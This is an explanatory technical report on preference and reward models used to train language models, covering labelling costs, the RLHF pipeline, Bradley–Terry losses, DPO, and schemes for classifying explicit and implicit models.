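# Preference models as proxies for human preferences: numerical explicit, non-numerical explicit and implicit models

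## What a preference model is and why it stands in for people

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs of an AI system people would prefer. Developers use its predictions in place of human judgements, mainly to train language models such as those behind ChatGPT, because this training requires far more judgements than people can supply. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes preference models as "proxies of human preferences". A proxy is a measurable substitute for something people cannot measure directly or often enough. A preference model's usefulness therefore depends on how closely its output matches the judgements it replaces, and on whether it still does so after a system has been trained to score highly on it.

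### Language models and preference labels

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the response. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. But a likely continuation of a prompt is not always what the user wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more story assignments of the same kind, which would be a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

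Developers often can't train a model on a formula for a good response, because in many applications they have only a verbal description of the goal (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The formulas that do exist tend to be crude. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from its baseline models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from its better models.

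The alternative is to ask people and learn from the preference labels they record. For example, one post in the data of Stiennon and colleagues came from a Reddit user who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary of it conveyed the general worry but attributed to the user doubts that the post never states outright. Another was accurate but mentioned only a fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. People can label such summaries in several ways. In a pairwise choice, a person picks the better of the two. A ranking orders three or more summaries. A score gives each summary a number, for instance from 1 to 7, and a yes/no label records whether it has some property, such as containing an invented fact. A written comment explains what is wrong with a summary or how to improve it.

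Choices and rankings are easy to collect but leave out how much better one response is, and why. Scores contain more information, but people find them harder to give consistently, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead. Rankings also produce more comparisons from the same reading. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. Comments add little time once an annotator has read the responses. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that annotators comparing two long responses took an average of 419 seconds to make only a choice, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons.

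### The cost of asking people

Suppose a training run produces three million responses and people judge them in pairs, making 1.5 million comparisons. This size is illustrative but not unreasonably large, since Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 run produced one million summaries. At 419 seconds each, the comparisons would take about 175,000 hours, or 87 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. That timing comes from deliberately hard questions with long responses, but even at one minute per comparison, the job would take 25,000 hours.

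Published prices for a single judgement support the same conclusion. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives a worked estimate for comparing summaries of Reddit posts, *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives ranges for annotation in general, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives rough current prices for preference data. The table's two right-hand columns show these figures multiplied by 1.5 million.

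| Source | Human, each | Model, each | Human, whole run | Model, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 | $0.75–1.5 million | $1,500–15,000 |
| Lambert | $1 or more | under $0.01 | $1.5 million or more | under $15,000 |

The human figures are probably too low for difficult material. At 419 seconds per comparison, $0.67 is less than $6 an hour, and the estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* leaves out the cost of training annotators. The model figures depend heavily on which model does the judging. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) priced a simpler task, labelling the opinions expressed in a text, at no more than $0.0025 per example for a model that researchers host themselves and about $0.36 for a premium commercial model, which is close to the cost of crowdworkers.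 So the saving is large only when a fairly cheap model can do the judging.

Having people judge responses during training would be slow as well as expensive. The model changes after every batch of responses, and the changed model writes the next batch, so nobody can collect the judgements in advance. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger model in batches of 256 summaries. With human judges, training would have stopped to wait for them almost 4,000 times.

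People can judge only a sample of outputs, so a preference model learns from their judgments to judge the rest. The dataset of Stiennon and colleagues contains 64,832 human comparisons, which took thousands of labeller hours, while a single training run used about fifteen times as many scores from the preference model. The same model can score further runs with no new labels. Some developers also have language models write the labels. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these synthetic labels perform comparably to human ones in academic work, but frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

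### From labels to a trained policy

The procedure of Ouyang and colleagues is the standard example of the whole reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pipeline. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. The resulting model could follow instructions to a degree, and it generated most of the responses that the contractors ranked in the next stage, which covered about 33,000 prompts.

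The researchers then fitted a preference model to the rankings. They took a copy of the language model, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). A preference model that outputs a number is called a reward model. Other kinds output a judgment in words, or need no separately trained model. The reward model can be much smaller than the language model it helps to train. Here it had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while the largest language model had 175 billion.

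In the last stage no person judges anything. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives prompts from a set of about 31,000 and writes responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the responses that scored well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

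Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ writes, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The first term is the expected score, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

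Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger policy with $\beta = 0.05$, and it ended at a KL divergence of 14, so the average penalty was 0.7 points of score. On their reward model's scale, a gap of 0.7 between two summaries corresponds to odds of about two to one that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point and still gain overall, provided that its average score rose by more than 0.7.

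According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. The second effect matters because of overoptimisation, the stage at which pushing the score higher makes the responses worse. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text, because RLHF had lowered its results on several public language benchmarks and raising $\beta$ had not fully reversed the decline.

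A preference model can also improve output without any change to the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Selection of this kind moves the distribution of responses too, by a KL divergence that Stiennon and colleagues calculated as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Reaching the 14 of their trained policy would take more than three million samples per prompt. Best-of-N is thus a mild form of optimisation. It needs no training, but every answer costs N times as much to generate.

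Developers also use preference models to filter training data, and researchers use them to evaluate finished systems. Jiang and colleagues describe a method in which a language model rates candidate training examples, and the ratings determine which ones are used to fine-tune that same model. CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven models using 263 human judgements and 2,898 automatic ones.

### Early history

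Machine agents learned from human ratings well before conversational language models existed; Jiang and colleagues trace such work back to the 2000s. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach, training neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward for everything else the agent did, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. In the robotics tasks, training with about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. For an Atari game, the researchers put the labour at about $36 and the computing at about $25, so human feedback was no longer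 the overwhelming expense.

In the same experiments, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and played endless volleys. They concluded that people have to keep supplying comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes.

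Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to large language models for one task, summarising Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A reward model trained on Reddit posts also agreed with labellers about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

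Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) moved from a single task to a general assistant that should be helpful, honest and harmless in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that models trained to predict rankings did much better than models trained to imitate good examples, and often improved more with size. They also studied an extra stage of preference-model training before the model is trained on human labels, with the aim of needing fewer labels.

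Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training labels had much the same preference. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written and judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had chosen.

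### Where error can enter

The method forms a chain:

true preferences → preference labels → preference model → optimised policy

True preferences are what the people concerned want from the system, though what that means is disputed. Labels record these preferences imperfectly. For example, the seven labellers who compared the two wedding-dress summaries split four to three. A label also covers only the responses shown, so the preferred one may still be wrong, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The labeller usually did not write the prompt and has to guess what the writer meant. The preference model then generalises from a limited set of labels to responses that nobody has judged, and it can score them wrongly. Optimisation favours responses that score well, including those that the preference model overrates.

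An error in human judgments can pass to the reward model and then to the model trained with it. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward humility about what can be known. They suspect that labellers came to favour responses that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. When they asked the finished model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

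## How the three classes are defined and where methods fall

Jiang and colleagues classify preference models by whether developers train a separate model to predict preferences and, if so, whether that model outputs numbers or language. A separate model that outputs numbers is a numerical explicit model; the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues is a typical example. A separate model that writes comments or judgements is a non-numerical explicit model, a class the 2024 text of the survey calls "Natural Language Explicit Modeling" in its heading. The preference model is implicit if developers train no separate model and take the preference signal from the policy itself or from an existing language model.

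Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows how thin the line between explicit and implicit can be. In DPO, developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The trained policy then contains a score for every response, its implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares this score with that of an ordinary reward model. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss function. They differ only in how they compute the reward:

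$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u\cdot h_{x,y} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In the explicit formula, $h_{x,y}$ is the list of numbers the network computes internally for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $u$ holds one learned weight for each number. The implicit formula compares the response's probability under the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under the reference model. If training makes a response three times as probable and $\beta$ is 0.1, its implicit reward is about 0.11.

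This difference affects what a model can learn. The explicit model's scoring layer has one weight per internal number, while the implicit model uses the language model's whole output layer, which has that many weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 4,096 weights against about 524 million. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a test with randomly assigned preference labels, in which the implicit model memorised the labels while the explicit model did no better than guessing, even on its training data. The extra capacity can therefore fit noise as well as real preferences.

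### Where common methods fall

The table applies the two questions to ten methods. A few of the placements depend on conventions, which the discussion below it explains.

| Method | Input | Output | What developers train | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and response | One number | A language model with a scoring layer | Numerical explicit |
| Multi-attribute reward model | Prompt and response | A number for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety | One model with several outputs, or one model per quality | Numerical explicit |
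| Step-level reward model | Problem and solution so far | A number for each step | A scoring model, on labels for single steps | Numerical explicit |
| Pairwise scorer | Prompt and two responses | The better response, or the strength of the preference | A comparison model, often a small one | Numerical explicit |
| Critic | Prompt and response | Written comments | A language model, on written critiques | Non-numerical explicit |
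| Trained judge | Prompt and one or more responses | Reasoning, then a verdict or score | A language model, on preference data | Non-numerical explicit |
| Judge with a scoring layer | Prompt and response | A written critique and a number | A language model with an added scoring layer | Non-numerical explicit |
| Rubric-based judge | Prompt, one or more responses, and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, combined into one result | Nothing, or the judge | Implicit; non-numerical explicit if developers train the judge |
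| DPO | Prompt and response | A scaled log ratio of two probabilities | The policy itself | Implicit |
| Instructed judge | Instructions, prompt and one or more responses | A score, choice or ranking | Nothing | Implicit |

The rubric-based judge has two entries in the last column because a rubric is only a list of criteria, and any judge can apply one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

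$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives weight 0.5 to advising a visit to a doctor, 0.3 to stating the right dose and 0.2 to brevity. A short reply that recommends a doctor but gets the dose wrong scores 0.7.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves the judging model unmodified and combines its preferences on the separate criteria outside the model, which makes it implicit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains the judge, because moderately sized language models often fail to apply complex rubrics. Several frontier models score sample responses against the rubric, and the median score on each criterion becomes the target. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge to match those targets and format its output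 correctly. This judge is a non-numerical explicit model, although other models supplied its training targets.

### Where the classification strains

Jiang and colleagues use "implicit" more broadly in their introduction than in their section on preference modelling. In the introduction, it covers both training a language model directly on preference labels and using an already aligned model as a judge, but the later section describes only the judge. They discuss DPO after that, under "preference usage", as one of several methods that make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable.

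DPO is a training algorithm, so the class of a model trained with it depends on what the model writes. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) describes a judge trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse judgements. This judge writes verdicts, so it is a non-numerical explicit model, whereas a policy trained with DPO to answer users is an implicit one.

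A DPO model can also serve as a separate reward model. In Reinforced Token Optimization, a method that Pan, Liang and Lin discuss in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), developers train a model with DPO and then use its implicit reward to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The DPO model would count as explicit by Jiang and colleagues' test, because it is trained separately for scoring. But its score is still a ratio of probabilities, and people still call it an "implicit reward".

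The line between numerical and language-based models is also unclear. A reward has to end up as a number for efficient use in training or selection, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). One of their examples, GenRM, checks a mathematical answer step by step in writing and then takes the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. Another, CLoud, writes a critique and has a scoring layer that outputs a number. Jiang and colleagues classify as numerical a system that predicts several attribute scores by writing them out as text. A more workable test is whether the model writes a readable assessment before it gives the score. GenRM and CLoud do, so they fit better with the critics than with the scalar models.

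Instructed judges raise the opposite difficulty, because they often output plain numbers although nobody has trained them to judge. Such a judge also soon changes class if its developers want to improve it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers moved from writing better prompts to fine-tuning judges on examples, and more recently to reinforcement learning. *CAMEL* (2026) gives several examples, including EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then gives a verdict. If a laboratory fine-tunes its instructed judge on preference data, the judge moves from the implicit class to the non-numerical explicit one, even if the prompt and the form of the answer stay the same.

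Two methods can use the same judge and fall into different classes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested two uses of an instructed language model. In one, the model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. In the other, it scored the policy's responses directly during reinforcement learning. Only the direct scorer is an implicit preference model. In the labelling set-up, the instructed model replaces the human annotators, and the preference model is the numerical reward model trained on its labels.

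Step-level scoring can also fall into any of the three classes. Jiang and colleagues classify it as numerical modelling, which fits the early examples. But Liu and colleagues list several newer step-level models, such as ThinkPRM, that write out their checks. An implicit reward can score every token, because the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens.

This report follows Jiang and colleagues' introduction in using "implicit model" for both the reward inside a trained policy and the instructed judge. Trained judges count as non-numerical, whether they end in a verdict or a score. The two implicit kinds have little in common except that neither has a reward model. A DPO policy is trained on a particular set of preference labels and can inherit their faults. An instructed judge may not have been trained on those labels, so its errors come from its general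 training and its instructions.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Several other surveys classify reward models by how they produce a score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative models, which have a scoring layer; generative models, which write their judgement; and implicit models, such as DPO. This classification is useful to someone building a reward model because each class is engineered differently.

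Liu and colleagues use only two main classes, discriminative and generative. They treat implicit models as a subtype of discriminative models because both output only a number. This division is most useful for weighing speed against explanation, since a generative model gives reasons that people can inspect but usually takes longer to produce a reward. They still need a special category for generative models with scalar outputs. Judges that use rubrics are similarly hard to place. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) puts them between scalar models, whose scores are opaque, and generative models, whose judgements vary more from one run to the next.

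Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, separates "model-based" methods, which use a dedicated reward model, from "model-free" methods, which get their training signal directly from preference data, rules or tools. This distinction helps in planning a training pipeline because it shows what has to exist before training can start. Wu divides dedicated reward models into scalar, generative and semi-scalar (those that give both a critique and a number). Developers can reuse a reward model on other tasks and in later rounds of training. Model-free methods are simpler and usually more stable, but tend to be tied to one task. Wu classifies DPO as model-free and, in a separate classification of reward formats (scalar, critique or implicit), its reward as implicit.

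Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish direct from model-based feedback, and treat the training algorithm as a separate matter. This makes it easy to see that DPO does not require a fixed set of human labels, since it can also learn from a judge's comparisons of fresh responses as the policy produces them. But both schemes classify instructed judges in a way that conflicts with their own definitions. Wu defines model-based methods as those that train a dedicated model, yet includes general language models that serve as judges. Gao and colleagues define direct feedback as needing no specially trained reward model, yet put these judges under model-based feedback.

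Pan and colleagues classify reward models by architecture, granularity (whether the model scores a whole answer or its parts) and the meaning of the reward. Classifying by meaning is useful for long chains of reasoning. A high score for a step might mean that the step is correct or that it is likely to lead to a correct final answer, and a correct step does not always make a correct final answer likely. Pan and colleagues place DPO's implicit reward in a further category, potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy.

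| Scheme | DPO | Instructed judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Implicit in the introduction, "preference usage" in the body | Implicit | Natural language explicit, if it writes critiques |
| Gao and colleagues | An algorithm, separate from the types of feedback | Model-based feedback | Model-based feedback |
| Zhong and colleagues | Implicit | Generative | Generative |
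| Wu | Model-free | Model-based, generative | Model-based, generative |
| Liu and colleagues | Discriminative, implicit subtype | Generative | Generative |
| Pan and colleagues | Model-based, reward shaping | Model-based, generative | Model-based, generative |

DPO thus counts as model-free for Wu but as model-based for Pan and colleagues. Comparing results for "implicit" or "model-free" methods across papers therefore requires checking which methods each paper includes under the label.

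Every scheme in the table except that of Jiang and colleagues groups instructed judges with trained ones. That makes sense for comparing running costs or the readability of the output, but the two are worth separating when judging how well a proxy matches human preferences. More or better preference labels can correct a trained judge, while an instructed judge changes only when someone rewrites its instructions or replaces the underlying model.

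### Implicit models and implicit feedback

"Implicit" also has a second meaning in this literature, where it describes feedback data. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a choice between two summaries. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which researchers infer a preference, such as a click, a copied answer or a user's next message. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) distinguishes preferences that users state directly from indirect signals about them. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) also separates deliberate human annotations from behavioural signals, some of which come from logs of real conversations.

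The two distinctions are independent. DPO usually produces an implicit model from explicit feedback, since its training pairs are deliberate choices. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) instead trains a model that is explicit in Jiang and colleagues' sense on implicit feedback, and calls this "implicit reward modeling". One difficulty it identifies is that such data contain no definite negative examples. A user who does not click a thumbs-up button may have disliked the answer or may have moved on.

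### When numbers can represent preferences

Scalar reward models and DPO both assign a single number to each response to a prompt. *Preference Modelling* (Öztürk, Tsoukias and Vincke, 2006) covers the older decision-theory question of when numbers can represent preferences. For a finite set of options, the standard result is that they can exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, counting indifference as an answer. They are transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Numbers cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. A majority vote can produce such a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive. Some representations add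 a threshold, so that a person prefers A to B only if A's number exceeds B's by more than that threshold.

The Bradley–Terry model imposes a stricter condition, because it also links the strengths of different preferences. If labellers prefer A to B by odds of two to one, and B to C by the same odds, the model implies odds of four to one for A over C. A pairwise scorer, or a judge that compares two responses, need not follow this rule and can even reproduce a cycle of preferences. However, it doesn't give each response an overall score, so ranking many responses takes many comparisons.

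## Numerical explicit models: trained models that give scores

A scalar reward model has a linear layer in place of a language model's usual final layer. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the network has computed for that token. The hidden state can carry information from everything before the token, so it can represent the prompt and response as a whole.

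### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model connects these scores with labellers' choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

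$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives this choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.17.

Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The model therefore learns most from pairs that it orders wrongly or scores almost equally. But the push never reaches zero, so scores can drift much further apart than the labellers' agreement justifies.

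### What a score means

Training on choices determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of those scores leaves the differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore good or bad only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses one reward model to score the responses in three public preference datasets. The last column is the difference between the two averages.

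| Dataset | Chosen responses, average | Rejected responses, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The rejected responses from Arena score 16 points higher on average than the chosen ones from HH-RLHF. This does not mean they are better, because, as Chang and colleagues point out, Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero across datasets. The gaps between chosen and rejected responses also need careful interpretation, since even the smallest, 4.18, corresponds to odds of about 65 to one, far more lopsided than labellers' choices usually are.

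The lack of a fixed zero point for scores does not normally matter in reinforcement learning. Adding the same offset to the score of every response to a prompt changes every policy's expected score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Offsets cause problems when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to discard all training examples below a fixed score.

### Other kinds of label

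The loss for a ranking is the average loss over every pair of responses in it. If the model gives three responses, from most to least preferred, scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the loss is 0.37 for the first and second, 0.40 for the second and third, and 0.20 for the first and third, which averages to 0.33. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the model overfitted when they shuffled these pairs into the dataset as separate examples. They therefore kept all the pairs from a ranking in the same training batch.

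Jiang and colleagues describe several ways to use labels that contain more or less than a plain choice. For a tie, developers average the losses for the two possible choices. If they know how likely people are to prefer a response, they weight the two losses by that probability, which makes it a soft target. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used soft targets from a language model. The reward models for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, instead used labels of how much better the chosen response was. They subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, with a larger margin for a clearer preference:

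$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

With a margin of 0.5, the gap of 0.8 in the example counts as 0.3. The probability in the loss falls to 0.57 and the loss rises to 0.55, so training pushes harder to separate the scores.

| Label for responses A and B | Loss when A scores 0.8 more than B | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 0.37 | None: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
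| A chosen, margin 0.5 | 0.55 | None: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
| 80% chance that people prefer A | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Tie | 0.77 | 0 |

Soft targets and ties thus set a definite target for the score gap. Margins make the gap harder to interpret. Suppose 69% of labellers choose A and every label has a margin of 0.5. The best-fitting gap is then about 1.03 instead of 0.8, and converting it back to a probability would wrongly suggest that 74% prefer A.

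A model can be trained to score responses using yes/no labels, each of which applies to a single response. The predicted probability of a "yes" is $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the score, so a score of 1.2 means a 77% predicted chance that the response has the property in question. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a meaningful zero, at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

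*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions under which the formula holds exactly. It assumes that every response has a fixed true quality, and that each annotator perceives that quality with some personal error and chooses the response that seems better. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's errors on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, which is the same for every prompt and every pair. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

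Requiring errors to look the same for every pair is a strong assumption. Suppose 95% of labellers notice that one response has broken formatting, but only 60% notice that another contains a serious mistake in a proof. The fitted gap is 2.94 for the formatting and 0.41 for the proof, so a policy gets about seven times as much reward for fixing the formatting as for fixing the proof. The gap measures how reliably people choose one response over another, which can differ greatly from how much the difference matters.

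The Bradley–Terry model was also originally used for a much less demanding task, estimating the strength of competitors that meet many times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of chatbots that used 1.7 million comparisons between 130 systems, more than 26,000 per system. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in just one comparison, and the model must also score responses that appear in none. This can work because the network gives similar responses similar hidden states, so a label for one response affects the scores of others like it. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network recovers the true differences in quality if their assumptions hold and quality varies smoothly with the representation.

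When the assumptions are slightly wrong, the model may still rank responses correctly. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce this, because the score gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit predicts 61% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C. The order is right, and each prediction is off by about five percentage points.

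### Cyclic preferences and pairwise models

Cyclic preferences are a worse problem, because no set of scores can represent them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work on learning from human feedback nevertheless uses a formula that rules them out. Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but groups can have them even if none of their members do.

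*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of people and three responses, A, B and C. One group always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, and the last always prefers C to B. Each group chooses at random on the other pairs. The table shows the population's preferences if the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of it, along with the best Bradley–Terry fit when labellers see each pair equally often.

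| Pair | Share who choose the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B or A | 65% | 48% |
| A or C | 67.5% | 51% |
| C or B | 67.5% | 51% |

Response A gets a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always answers A, although 65% of people would choose B over A. If the first group grew to 40% and the others shrank to 30% each, the policy would switch entirely to B. With a KL penalty, the policy sometimes gives other answers but still favours the one with the highest score. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the best policy for the groups in the table answers A 56% of the time and B 15%.

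A pairwise model avoids the problem because it reads both responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Munos and colleagues trained a language model to do this using people's choices between summaries. The prompt describes the model as an expert rater of summaries and includes a text and two summaries of it. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the output is the share of people who prefer the first response. Bradley–Terry scores also depend on which pairs the labellers saw. In the example, B would score higher than A if most of the labels compared those two.

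Without scores, there is no single number for the policy to maximise. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, in this case a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the example, this policy gives answers A and B 35% of the time each and answer C 30% of the time. They consider this a better match for a divided population than always giving the same answer. However, each user gets a random answer, regardless of their group.

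To approximate the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues generate one response from the policy and another from a blend of the policy and the reference model. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response is better, minus one half. In a summarisation experiment, a large language model acting as judge preferred responses from the best version of this method to those from ordinary RLHF 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, because the two methods were trained with different kinds of preference model.

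### The general preference model

Scoring 100 responses takes 100 runs of a scalar model, but comparing each with every other takes 4,950 runs of a pairwise one. Pairwise models can also change their answer when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that avoids both problems. It reads each response separately, as a scalar model does, but outputs several numbers for it. In the simplest case, response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the comparison with response $j$ is

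$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - a_j b_i,\qquad P(i \succ j)=\sigma\big(s(i \succ j)\big)$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, $s$ is $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if three responses are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, each beats the next with a probability of 0.70, so the preferences form a cycle. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $s$, so their order cannot affect which one the model prefers. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and weights them according to the prompt.

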